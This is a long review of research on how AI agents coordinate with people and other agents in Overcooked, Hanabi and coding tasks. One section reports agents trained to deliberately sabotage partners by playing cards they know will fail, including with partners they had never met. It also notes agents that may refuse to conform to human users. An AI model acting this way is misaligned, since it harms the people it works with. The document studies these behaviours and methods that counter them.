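The human study recruited 148 students and analysed responses from 130, of whom 70 had never played Overcooked. Each student played ten one-minute games, one with the COLE agent and one with an agent from one of four older methods in each of the five original kitchens. The students then compared their two partners. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, COLE averaged 0.88 against self-play, 0.85 against fictitious co-play, 0.70 against population-based training and 0.68 against MEP.

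The COLE agent also scored higher than the others with people in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. Those scores don't measure how much the partners relied on each other, which Biswas and colleagues later measured. In Cramped Room most of the agents scored about the same, and in Coordination Ring the COLE agent scored slightly lower than the MEP agent. The MEP agent always went round the ring anticlockwise, so people learned its route and adapted to it. The COLE agent varied its route, which led to more conflicts.

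The result from Coordination Ring suggests that an agent need not be adaptable to be compatible with people, because a person can adapt to it if its habit is easy to recognise. The same rigid agent did worse with AI partners that couldn't adjust as people do, so cross-play among AI agents would have been a misleading measure of how well it suits humans.

### A name or an explanation?

Li and colleagues' verbal definition of cooperative incompatibility is that a participant is "unable to align with certain specific partners". This describes a failure without explaining it, so it is circular to say that two cooks score badly together because they are incompatible. The definition would also fit a partner that has a different goal or misses a cue. In one of Li and colleagues' own examples, an agent spoils tomato soup with onions, and its preference is hard to separate from habit.

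Their formal criterion is more precise but measures something else. It counts a new strategy as cooperatively incompatible if its preference centrality is above 0, meaning that at least one other strategy scores higher with a different partner than with the new one. A newcomer that scored 9 with every partner would therefore be incompatible if two older strategies scored 10 together, while one that scored 4 with every partner would count as compatible if all the existing pairs scored 3.

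The definition based on matching partners is more specific because it requires each policy to do well with some partner, which rules out incompetence, and both partners to share a goal, which rules out misalignment. But it only shows that the problem lies in the pairing. To explain the failure, a researcher would also have to identify where the policies diverge, for example that the carrier never looks at the middle counter, and predict that changing this one habit would restore the score.

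### Playing badly on purpose

An agent trained to fail with others can either adopt a convention that is incompatible with theirs or recognize that it is playing with a stranger and deliberately play badly. Cross-play scores may be equally low in both cases.

Cui and colleagues tested for this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. If someone plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game with a score of 0.

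Cui and colleagues trained agents with a simpler version of LIPO, called self-play worst response. Each agent played three-quarters of its training games with itself and the rest with a fixed partner under an inverted reward, so that every point lost counted as a gain. The agents averaged almost 24 points with themselves and nearly 0 with the partner they had trained against. The researchers then counted acts of sabotage, defined as playing a card that the agent knew from earlier hints could not be played. The agents did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times per game with those partners, and 1.6 times on average with partners they had never met.

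Cui and colleagues developed a method called ADVERSITY to stop an agent from deliberately playing badly only with strangers. It builds on off-belief learning, in which an agent learns as if a fixed policy had made all the earlier moves, so that those moves can't acquire a private meaning. At each step of training, ADVERSITY randomly decides whether the agent should treat its partner as itself or as the policy it is supposed to differ from, and reinterprets the whole game so far to match. As a result, the agent can no longer use the history to identify its partner.

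ADVERSITY agents also scored about 24 when paired with themselves, but sabotaged no more than 0.1 times per game, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes and risky bets. Their cross-play scores varied with the partner, as expected from a real clash of conventions. One agent, trained to differ from a partner that favours hints about card numbers, scored about 2 with that partner, 20 with one that favours hints about colour, and 21 with an agent trained by off-belief learning. The corresponding worst-response agent scored about 1 or less with all three.

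These saboteurs are better described as misaligned than as incompatible. They can identify the card that would hurt the team, and they play it. Training rewarded them for losing with one fixed partner, and they also sabotaged games with partners they had never met. Low cross-play scores within a population of such agents are therefore poor evidence of clashing conventions. This objection doesn't apply to Carroll and colleagues' result, because their self-play agents were never rewarded when a partner failed.

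Charakorn and colleagues concede on a poster about LIPO that their agents have an incentive to act adversarially towards agents that behave differently, and might refuse to conform to a human user. But they intend these agents as practice partners, and expect an adaptive agent trained with them to learn to go along with whatever its partner is doing. They found that training with LIPO populations made agents more robust in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Cui and colleagues see no value in adapting to sabotage, because they don't consider it a meaningfully different way to play.

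*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) also rewards low cross-play scores to keep conventions diverse, but adds "mixed-play" to discourage agents from deliberately playing badly when a position looks unfamiliar. In mixed-play, a combination of self-play and cross-play moves leads to a random position in the game, and from there the agent has to earn as much reward as it can with its own partner. Agents trained on the resulting conventions exceeded human-level performance when playing with real users.

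*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) imposes the more general condition that every policy be the best response to some possible partner. Passing and carrying both meet this condition, since each is the best response to a partner who does the same. Deliberately wasting a life in Hanabi would not normally meet it, because no partner would make that the best response.

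### Zero-shot coordination in 2026

By late 2026, AI agents had closed most of the cross-play gap with one another on the benchmarks that defeated earlier methods. In work dated 30 November, Chirra and colleagues gave large language models the rules and two hours to code a policy that would work with independently written partners. The models could test their policies only in self-play. Each run started afresh with a differently worded prompt, and the finished code played without further help from the model.

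The table shows average scores in OvercookedV2 for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, and for older methods. "Stranger" means a policy from another run of the same method.

| Kitchen | Self-play training: copy / stranger | Best of four older methods: stranger | Claude Fable 5.1: copy / stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 212 / 203 |
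| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 6 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 6 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 231 / 218 |

The last two kitchens require partners to settle on a convention while they play. Chirra and colleagues found code that signalled a convention, detected when the partner departed from it and then tried to establish another. Pairs of policies written by different companies' models also worked together better than pairs in which both came from the same earlier method.

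Models trained on much the same text may share more assumptions than two agents trained from scratch. Chirra and colleagues checked how much the models might be relying on remembered solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, yet its policies beat every older method in cross-play, and the models also did well in two newly designed kitchens. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, but common background knowledge may still have helped, and people also depend on such knowledge when they cooperate with strangers.

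In another experiment, the researchers kept the model and the time limit the same but asked for the highest possible self-play score instead of a policy that would suit strangers. More capable models reached higher self-play scores and showed larger cross-play gaps. Greater ability thus made agents better at whichever the objective rewarded, exploiting private conventions for self-play or avoiding them for cross-play.

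Agents that coordinate well with one group of unfamiliar partners may still coordinate poorly with another. In Hanabi, one standard method produced agents that averaged 24.5 points with themselves and 24.4 with agents from other training runs. The same agents averaged 4.4 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's policies averaged 14.9 with this bot. After the model read a description of the conventions, its policies averaged 20.3 without any practice with the bot, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself.

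Chirra and colleagues did not test live human partners, but Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, using agents trained by older techniques. They found that self-play agents form private conventions even when they practise in many different kitchens, which earlier work had suggested could be enough to make them good partners for people. In Counter Circuit, when an agent stood just below the right-hand pot with an onion, some of their self-play agents tended to go left and others to move up towards the pot. In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained in varied environments coped with new locations but did much worse with new partners.

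Their own method trains an agent with a population of such partners across many kitchens and has it predict what happens next, which requires anticipating its partner. They tested it with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens the agent had not seen in training. It scored significantly higher than five other methods, including fictitious co-play, MEP and the mixed-play method, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

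*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also tested its agents with real players in the original Overcooked kitchens. Human-AI teams generally scored lower than AI-AI teams, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience of the game. Inexperience would lower the score even with a perfectly matched partner, but an agent whose routine only an experienced player could follow would lower it too.

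## Missed signals: cues that a partner does not notice, understand or use

An experienced Overcooked player will usually guess what an onion on the middle counter is for. A beginner may walk past it despite knowing how to cook an onion that somebody hands over, and the team then loses points because the beginner missed the signal.

### From cue to response

For the agent to cook the person's onion, the person first has to produce a cue, here by putting the onion within reach. The agent then has to perceive the onion, interpret it as meant for the pot, and act by picking it up.

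Any of these steps can fail. If the person stands at the counter holding the onion and waits for the agent to come over, they haven't produced a usable cue, so the agent hasn't missed one. Perception fails when a human player is watching the pot and never sees the onion. An AI agent in the original kitchens always receives the onion as an input, but after training, its network may give that input no weight. Interpretation fails if the agent treats the onion as something the person put down to free their hands. An agent may also interpret the onion correctly but not act on it, because another routine, such as fetching a dish, takes over before the agent reaches the counter.

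*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a similar series of levels for conversation. A listener may not notice that the speaker said anything, may notice but not hear it correctly, may hear it correctly but not understand it, or may understand what the speaker meant. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and she answers, "have a car?" Barbara has understood the start of the question but isn't sure of the end, so she asks Alan to confirm it.

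Many cues between partners are harder to recognize as signals than a question is, because they are also ordinary parts of the task, like putting an onion on a counter while cooking. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that players of the card game Hanabi see every move their partners make, so any move can convey something beyond its direct effect. A player who gets a hint can assume the partner meant it to be useful and consider why the partner chose it. The roboticist Ross Knepper applies the idea to robots that share a hallway with people or help them assemble things. In these settings, a well-chosen movement can show a person what the robot is about to do.

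People can also read meaning into actions that nobody intended as signals. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, adapt an example in which Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. If Alice turns down a lot of side streets, Bob may wrongly decide that she is lost and stop following. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may wrongly decide that he now knows the way and drive on without him. Similarly, when partners share a routine that calls for a certain response to a problem, a partner who doesn't respond appears to be signalling that there is no problem.

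### Offers that a partner understands and declines

An agent may also understand the signal but leave the onion where it is because another action is better. Kruijff-Korbayová (2008), in *Grounding*, adds a state to the ladder in which the listener has understood the speaker and is considering whether to take up the joint project the speaker proposes. An agent that reaches this state and declines hasn't missed the signal.

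In Overcooked, an agent may notice an onion that its partner left on the counter and still have a good reason not to use it. If a finished soup is waiting, serving it first may earn the team more than starting another. An agent that earns points only for onions it fetched itself would also leave the onion, but because its reward is misaligned with the team's. In both cases the onion stays on the counter, just as it would if the agent had not noticed it. Studies that count how often agents leave a partner's objects unused therefore count refusals and oversights together.

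Removing the agent's reason for refusing can distinguish these cases. Once the finished soup is out of the way, an agent that declined the onion should come back for it, but one that missed the cue will probably walk past again. The misaligned agent should change its behaviour if it starts earning points for onions that the person fetched.

People often make a refusal visible so that their partners don't have to infer it. Klein and colleagues argue that joint activity rests on a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement to support coordination. Partners who accept it acknowledge signals, show how they understood them, and tell the others before dropping out. An agent that silently ignores an onion does none of this, even if its decision was correct.

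### Common ground

Common ground is what partners know, believe and assume together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tennis players, who must assume that they share the rules, the ability to serve and volley, a view of their surroundings and a commitment to the game they are playing.

Clark and Brennan call the process of adding to this stock "grounding". In their model, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents something, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. If Alan speaks a question to Barbara, he hasn't succeeded in asking her anything until she shows that she has understood. The partners aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, so a legal contract needs more checking than small talk.

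People look for positive evidence that they have been understood and don't assume that silence means success. Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds of evidence: acknowledgements such as a nod or "uh huh", a relevant next turn such as an answer to a question, and continued attention. In the kitchen, picking up the onion is equivalent to a relevant next turn. An agent that stopped and turned towards the counter would at least show attention, giving the person a reason to leave the onion there a little longer. Without any evidence, the person can't tell whether to wait, try another spot or give up on passing.

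Grounding also explains why people's cues are often brief. Clark and Brennan propose that partners try to minimise their combined work. Saying something rough and letting the listener ask about it can take less effort than composing a perfect sentence, but this only works if the listener asks. A person who treats an AI agent the same way may give it sketchy cues and count on a request for clarification that never comes.

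Common ground lets experienced partners be even briefer. Klein and colleagues give the example of a relay race, where the incoming runner need only shout "stick" for the next runner to reach back an open hand. Someone who had never run a relay would hear the word but not know what to do. Klein and colleagues stress, however, that partners have to keep testing and repairing their common ground as the work changes.

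Part of the signal is what has happened so far, which an agent that reads only the present state of the kitchen can't use. A person finds the fourth onion in a row a much clearer signal than the first, but this agent can't tell the two apart if everything else in the kitchen is the same.

### Messages that change nothing

A signal that carries plenty of information may still have no effect on the partner who receives it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate the two questions. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent would change its behaviour. If *o* is what the receiver observes, *m* is a message and **0** is a blank message, positive listening requires that for some *m*

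‖π(*o*, **0**) − π(*o*, *m*)‖ > 0

where the bars measure how far apart the expected courses of play are. Both definitions are loose enough that most communicating agents satisfy them to some degree, so the useful question is how much signaling or listening takes place.

Lowe and colleagues tested this with pairs of AI agents and no human players. In each round, both agents saw a new, randomly drawn table of payoffs, sent each other a message at no cost, and then acted at the same time. The agents' interests only partly overlapped, so they were not a team with a single goal.

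After training, the messages looked meaningful. The researchers measured how much a message revealed about its sender's next action, using

SC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [ *p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*)) ]

Speaker consistency is zero if an agent's message and its action are independent. It averaged 0.202 in games with two actions per player, and plots of the agents' behaviour showed that one agent clearly signalled its next action.

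The receiving agent almost completely ignored the messages. When the researchers changed the message and recalculated what the receiver would do, the effect was within 2 per cent of its lowest possible value in 89 per cent of the two-action games and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight actions. When they trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it reached the receiver, speaker consistency was still 0.198.

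This happened because each agent used a single network to produce both its action and its message, so whatever the network computed to choose the action also affected the message. With separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

This is a clear case of signaling without listening, but the receiver lost little by ignoring the message because it already had the information. Lowe and colleagues also trained a small network to predict an agent's action and found that it did about as well from the payoffs alone as with the message added. They warn against testing for listening by cutting off a trained agent's messages, because a neural network may fail when its input looks unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful.

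### What a signal is worth

How much a team loses by missing a signal depends on what the agent would have done without it. Suppose half of an agent's partners pass onions and half carry them. As before, the team scores 10 if both pass, 8 if both carry and 3 if they differ. An agent that always passes averages (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5, and one that always carries averages (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5. An agent that reads each partner correctly and matches its choice averages (10 + 8) / 2 = 9. Reading the partner therefore adds 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 points a game over always passing.

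If the share of partners who pass is *p*, always passing earns 3 + 7*p*, always carrying earns 8 − 5*p*, and reading the partner earns 8 + 2*p*. The value of the signal is the gap between reading the partner and the better of the two fixed routines:

*V*(*p*) = min( 7*p*, 5(1 − *p*) )

It is zero when all partners are alike, because the agent then has nothing to find out. It peaks at about 2.9 points when *p* is 5/12, where the agent has no reason to prefer either routine.

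These figures assume that the agent always reads the signal correctly. If half of partners pass and the agent reads each kind of partner correctly with probability *q*, an agent that follows its reading scores 3 + 6*q* on average. That beats always passing only if *q* is above 7/12, or about 58 per cent. An agent that is right less often should ignore the cue. One that is always wrong would score 3 every time, far worse than an agent that never noticed the cue.

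Reading a partner also takes time. The adapter from the previous section, which watches its partner before settling on a routine, scored 9 with the passer and 7 with the carrier. With equal numbers of each, it averages 8, so it gains 1.5 of the possible 2.5 points. In a very short game, an agent might do better to pick a routine without watching its partner first.

### Hints that people can read

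The clearest evidence from human-AI teams comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players need hints to learn about their own cards. *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams* (Liang, Proft and colleagues, 2019) studied an agent that uses implicature, or what a remark suggests beyond its literal content. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reports that 41 per cent of the participants paired with this agent thought their teammate was human, compared with 24 per cent of those paired with a baseline built on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The study collected 246 completed surveys. The result suggests that people notice when a partner's hints have a purpose, though thinking a partner is human doesn't show that they understood the hints.

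*An Intentional AI for Hanabi* describes an agent that chooses hints to convey what it wants its partner to do, following the philosopher H. P. Grice's maxims that speakers should be relevant and clear. In 1,211 games with 224 people, the agent scored significantly higher than baseline agents.

Fukushima and colleagues estimate how much such hints convey beyond their literal content. For each card a person plays, they calculate the chance that it will fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. If eight possibilities are equally likely and three of them can be played, the chance of failure is 5/8. They average these chances over many plays and subtract the actual failure rate. The difference, which they call the convention gap, should be zero over many games if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond the literal content, the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside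 information.

In games between two humans, the literal chance of failure averaged 31.4 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent of plays failed. These players used an online platform whose community publishes its conventions, so they were probably better than most at reading each other. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, so the players weren't simply choosing the safest-looking card.

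Fukushima and colleagues then analysed 2,035 games between people and three AI agents. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same, and also treats the person's hints as advice to play or discard. Outer gives informative hints without reasoning about intent.

| AI partner | Literal chance that the person's play fails | Actual failure rate | Failure rate when the person plays straight after a hint |
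|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 30.8% |

People took similar literal risks with all three agents but failed about twice as often with Outer. The website assigned the agent at random for each game, and the difference remained when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different agents, so differences between players can't fully explain it. Outer's hints gave people slightly more information than the other agents' hints did, ruling out more possibilities across their hands, but the cards they pointed to were less often playable. The failures seem to come from how Outer produces cues. People may have treated its hints as advice to play when Outer had chosen them for another reason.

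People may even have read meaning into the absence of a hint. About 5 per cent of the cards they played with AI partners were ones that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 84 per cent of the time, although the literal chance of failure was only 72 per cent. Between two humans, such plays failed 22 per cent of the time, compared with a literal chance of 69 per cent. A habit of inference that works well with another person may therefore mislead a player whose partner doesn't share it, although the failure rates can't show what the players were thinking.

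The same games show that an agent can send signals well but make no use of those it receives. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* distinguishes the ability to infer the meaning of a partner's actions from the ability to convey information through one's own, and Intentional has only the second. Only 4 of its 4,979 plays carried any risk of failure given the literal content of the hints, so it almost never acted on a person's hint that meant "play this" but didn't prove the card safe. Full did take such risks. Its plays had an average literal chance of failure of 32 per cent, but only 15 per cent failed, which suggests that it inferred more from people's hints than their literal content.

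### Whether a missed signal is just an incompatible policy

Intentional's designers gave it no rule for treating hints as advice, so it seems more natural to say that its policy didn't suit its partners than that it missed their signals. One could even argue that every missed signal is a case of incompatible policies.

An agent's policy determines how it responds to everything it observes, including a partner's cues, so an agent that ignores an onion on the counter is following its policy. If two partners each do well with someone else but score badly together, their policies are incompatible by definition, and calling the problem a "missed signal" seems only to rename it.

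The argument is right about what a policy covers. If we wrote out the agent's policy as a huge table, it would have an entry for "onion on the middle counter", with the action "go to the dispenser". That entry would not show whether the agent has a routine for cooking the person's onions.

An agent's responses to other cues can show whether it has a suitable routine that a particular cue fails to trigger. Suppose one agent ignores onions that the person leaves on the middle counter but cooks any onion that the person puts right beside the pot. A second agent ignores every onion it didn't fetch itself, wherever the person leaves it and whatever else the person does. Both agents ignore the onion on the middle counter, but only the first has a cooking routine that the person could trigger by moving the onion.

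A missed signal can then be defined as a case in which the agent has the fitting response but fails to select it. The agent has the response if some cue that the partner could give in the task would produce it, and otherwise lacks it.

Even if every missed signal involves a fact about a policy, the repair depends on which fact it is. If the agent watches the pot, the person can solve the problem by moving the onions, without any change to the agent. A developer could also train it to recognize more kinds of cue. If the agent cooks only its own onions, clearer cues won't help, and the developer has to teach it a new routine, for example by having it practise with partners who pass onions.

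The argument also leaves out perception. If a human player never sees the onion, their policy never receives the cue. Where a player looks is often part of the policy too, but the repair is again different, since a sound when the onion lands might be enough.

Some failures belong under both headings. AI agents in a maze can misdirect each other because they read the same coordinates differently. Both can send and follow directions, but their conventions for describing a location clash, so telling one partner what the other means may be enough to fix the problem. Chirra and colleagues found something similar in Hanabi. After a language model read a description of another player's conventions, the policies it wrote scored much better with that player.

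The distinction is also a matter of degree. An agent that cooks one in ten of the onions passed to it has some version of the routine, and researchers would have to decide how reliably an agent must respond before they count it as able to do so.

### Recognising how a team is working

Most of the methods in the previous section prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by varying the partners it practises with. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also train it to recognise how the current team is coordinating. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), starts by building a pool of AI teams with different styles of play. During this stage, an agent earns extra reward when its action makes it more likely that a teammate will soon follow up with an important move. The bonus is

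max( *q* − ω, 0 )

where ω is the predicted chance of the follow-up given the situation alone, and *q* is the predicted chance once the agent's action is known. Putting an onion where a partner will pick it up would earn the bonus, while putting it where the partner will ignore it would not.

A second network then learns to recognise the teams in the pool from a stretch of recent play, including where each player stands and faces, what they hold and what they do. For a new team, it estimates the probability *p*(*k*) that the current play belongs to each known team *k*. Every known team also has a quality score, *S*(*k*), between 0 and 1. The estimated quality of the current play is

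*Q* = Σ *p*(*k*) *S*(*k*)

In training, the final agent receives a bonus whenever *Q* rises over the next few steps. If play looks equally like a team of quality 0.9 and one of quality 0.5, *Q* is 0.7. If the agent's next moves make it look 90 per cent like the better team, *Q* rises to 0.86 and the bonus is 0.16. When the agent plays with people, it still receives the recogniser's summary of how the team has been working.

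Sheng and Paleja tested IBTS in Overcooked with 30 people. Ten played alone with the agent, and the other 20 joined it in pairs, making ten teams of three. Players were not allowed to talk, so they had to rely mainly on each other's actions. The game advanced only when everyone had chosen a move, which gave people more time to read those actions than they would have in ordinary play.

In a two-player kitchen called Pipeline, where an onion must go through more steps to reach a pot, teams with the IBTS agent averaged 251 points. Teams with an agent trained by MEP averaged 217, and those with an agent trained by GAMMA, which uses partners from a generative model, averaged 174. In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, teams averaged 479 with IBTS, 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. The differences were statistically significant in these two combinations of kitchen and team size, out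 of six tested.

This result gives some support to the idea that agents should learn to recognise how a team works, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of recognition, because the IBTS agent also practised with different partners and earned an additional reward. Despite the higher scores, participants in the three-player teams trusted the agent less than their human teammate.

### A user who edits the code

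Coding agents often work on code that the user can also change. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed a collection of real coding sessions and found that 59 per cent contained code changes attributed to the user. Each change is an ordinary action that may also be a cue to what the user wants.

Their own experiment used a simulated user and no human participants. Nine AI models each tried to fix bugs in 200 software tasks. When an agent reached an important piece of code, the researchers inserted into it a small edit that conflicted with the correct solution, and added a message presenting the edit as the user's work. They tried to apply the edit up to three times per task. Before using an edit, they checked that it didn't solve the task and that the code still failed its tests when they combined the edit with a known correct fix.

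The edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Tan and colleagues then examined 526 runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3 per cent of these runs, the final code still contained the user's conflicting behaviour.

Not all of these failures were missed signals. The simulated user was confident and wrong, became firmer with each message, and by the third was insisting that the agent stop reverting the edit. An agent that gave in had noticed and understood the user. In 13.9 per cent of the failed runs, the agent did challenge the edit but replaced the user's code with something else that was also wrong.

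A comparison on four of the models helps to separate noticing from deferring. Messages without edits changed the share of tasks solved by between −2 and +3 points. Silent edits lowered it for every model, by 1 to 9.5 points, even though no user urged the agent to keep them. This fits a failure to notice or check the changed code, although an agent might also have seen it and assumed it belonged there. Announcing the edits should have helped if the agents had merely failed to notice them, but it helped only GLM 5.1, whose loss shrank from 4 points to 1.5. The other three did slightly worse than with silent edits. However, the announcements also urged agents to accept the edits, and each condition had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

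Tan and colleagues also tried helpful edits, which were steps towards the correct solution but not enough to solve the task. Seven models solved 75.1 per cent of tasks on their own and 75.0 per cent with these edits. Interruption alone therefore did little harm, but the agents didn't benefit from the edits either. The agents may have ignored the edits or already worked out what they contained, since each edit arrived only after the agent had changed that part of the code.

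## How much partners rely on each other in Overcooked

Overcooked makes it easier than coding does to see whether one partner uses another's work, because the game records who puts each object down and who picks it up. In a study presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Biswas and colleagues counted how often people and four kinds of AI agent used each other's work. In a kitchen where one cook could do the whole job, the agents left at least 70 per cent of people's offers unused.

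### Tasks that need two cooks

The study compares a kitchen where cooperation is required with one where it is optional. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) formalize this distinction in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*. They call a problem *k*-agent solvable if some group of *k* agents from the team can reach the goal. Cooperation is required if the team can reach the goal but the problem is not 1-agent solvable, so every workable plan involves at least two agents.

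Forced Coordination meets this definition. As Li and colleagues describe it, the onions and dishes are on the left, the pots and serving area are on the right, and neither cook can cross. Each soup takes three onions and a dish, so the cook on the left has to pass four objects to the cook on the right. Zhang and Kambhampati trace many such problems to differences in what agents can do or where they can go, as with delivery trucks that each stay in one city. A "super agent" with the whole team's abilities could solve these problems alone. In Forced Coordination, that would be a cook who could reach both halves of the kitchen.

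In Counter Circuit, either cook can reach everything by walking round the central counter. Zhang and Kambhampati say that when one agent is enough, using more becomes "an efficiency matter", for instance a way to finish sooner. When Carroll and colleagues discarded poor recordings of human play, they estimated that a person working alone in Counter Circuit could earn about 180 points in 1,200 timesteps, which is nine soups, or three in a game of 400 timesteps.

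Whether cooperation is required also depends on the goal. One cook can serve three soups in 400 timesteps, but serving six might require two cooks. Zhang and Kambhampati's basic model doesn't include time, and they note that adding it can only increase the number of problems that require cooperation. Cooperation is therefore "optional" in Counter Circuit in the sense that a lone cook can serve soup, even if they can't keep up with a good pair.

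### Matching effects to preconditions

To find out when one cook relies on the other, Biswas and colleagues translate each game into STRIPS, a notation from automated planning. STRIPS describes the kitchen as a list of facts, such as "the counter is empty". Each action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must be true before a cook can take it. Taking the action makes the facts in add(*a*) true and the facts in del(*a*) false.

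An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players, in which the giver's action supplies something that the receiver's later action needs:

add(*a*_giver) ⊆ pre(*a*_receiver)

The onion on the middle counter shows how this works. The timesteps below are invented.

| Timestep | Action | What it needs | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Person puts an onion on the counter | Counter is empty | Onion is on the counter |
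| 14 | Agent picks up the onion | Onion is on the counter | Agent has the onion |
| 20 | Agent puts the onion in a pot | Agent has the onion | Onion is in the pot |
| 60 | Either cook serves the soup | That cook has the soup | Soup is served |

The actions at timesteps 10 and 14 form an interdependence because the person's action at 10 met a condition for the agent's action at 14. The action at 14 also met a condition for the one at 20, but the agent took both, so they don't count as an interdependence.

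Taken literally, the formula is too strict. Putting down an onion also frees the person's hands, which the agent doesn't need to pick the onion up. If free hands count as an effect, the effects are no longer a subset of the agent's preconditions. The formula gives the intended result only if the comparison is limited to facts about the object being passed, as in Biswas and colleagues' example.

Not every handover helps the team, so Biswas and colleagues define a constructive interdependence as one that is both goal-reaching and non-looping.

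The goal-reaching condition depends on what finally happens to the object. The onion in the table ends up in a soup that somebody serves, so the handover qualifies. The handover would not qualify if time had run out with the onion still in a half-filled pot. The same handover can therefore pass or fail because of something much later, such as a collision on the way to the serving area.

The non-looping condition excludes objects that just go back and forth. The giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Suppose the person puts an onion on the counter, the agent picks it up and puts it back, and the person then carries it to the pot. This creates one interdependence in each direction, and the onion ends up in a soup. But the first handover fails the condition because the person gets the same onion back, and the second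 fails because the person had already held it.

If a person passes an empty dish across the counter and the agent passes it back full of soup, both handovers can count, because the dish is no longer in the same state.

A constructive interdependence can still waste time. For example, a person standing at the pot with an onion could put it on the counter next to the pot and let the agent drop it in. That handover is goal-reaching and non-looping, but it is slower than the person putting the onion straight into the pot.

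The measure also misses some teamwork. Biswas and colleagues designed it to capture sequential and reciprocal interdependence, where work passes in one direction or in both. It leaves out pooled interdependence, where members contribute separately to a shared total, and actions that partners must take at the same time. Two cooks who each make their own soups and step out of each other's way could therefore score zero.

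Biswas and colleagues also count trigger actions to study offers that the partner never uses. A trigger action creates a condition that the partner could use, whether or not the partner does. For example, putting an onion on the middle counter is a trigger action even if no one picks it up.

### Four kinds of agent

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained by fictitious co-play, MEP, HSP and COLE, which all use a varied pool of training partners.

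These agents played with copies of themselves, a model of human play, people, and a scripted partner that followed a known coordination routine. The scripted partner is useful because its purpose is clear, but the agents still failed to respond to the interactions it started.

The table gives the main results for the two kitchens. The first row covers games with people, and its ranges span the four kinds of agent.

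| | Counter Circuit (cooperation optional) | Forced Coordination (cooperation required) |
|---|---|---|
| Offers that agents left unused | 70% to 98% | 37% to 41% |
| Correlation between reward and constructive interdependence | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Teams in Counter Circuit often scored well with very few constructive interdependencies. The agents also seldom started interactions themselves, in either kitchen.

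The 2025 version of the paper is inconsistent in several places. It gives the number of participants as both 36 and 31, and one result is 0.83 in a table but 1.83 in the text. It describes MEP's reward of 140 as the highest, although HSP's is 160. It also leaves unclear whether the team's goal is one soup or three. These problems seem unlikely to explain the gap between 41 and 70 per cent, but they are a good reason not to read much into small differences between the four agents.

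### What the correlations mean

The correlation of 0.81 in Forced Coordination owes a lot to the floor plan. Each soup earns 20 points and needs four handovers, each of which is constructive if the soup is served. If *I* is the number of constructive interdependencies, then by the definition

score = 20 × (*I* / 4) = 5*I*

Counting strictly by the definition would make the correlation perfect. The reported correlation is lower, which suggests that the actual count departs from the definition, perhaps by including onions still in a pot when time ran out. Either way, a high correlation in this kitchen doesn't show that an inclination to cooperate makes teams better, because no team could score without handing items over.

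In Counter Circuit, the correlation between interdependence and reward is 0.19, so differences in interdependence account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in reward (0.19 squared). This supports Biswas and colleagues' main claim that a team's score is a poor measure of how much its members cooperate when they don't have to.

Nearly all the teams had low interdependence, and a correlation tends to be weak when one of the quantities hardly varies, so the weak correlation doesn't show that passing onions is pointless. If no team passes onions well, we can't tell from the data how much a team would gain by doing so.

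### Whether the same agents played in both kitchens

Different trained agents probably played in the two kitchens, so the table probably doesn't show that the same agent takes more of its partner's offers when it has to.

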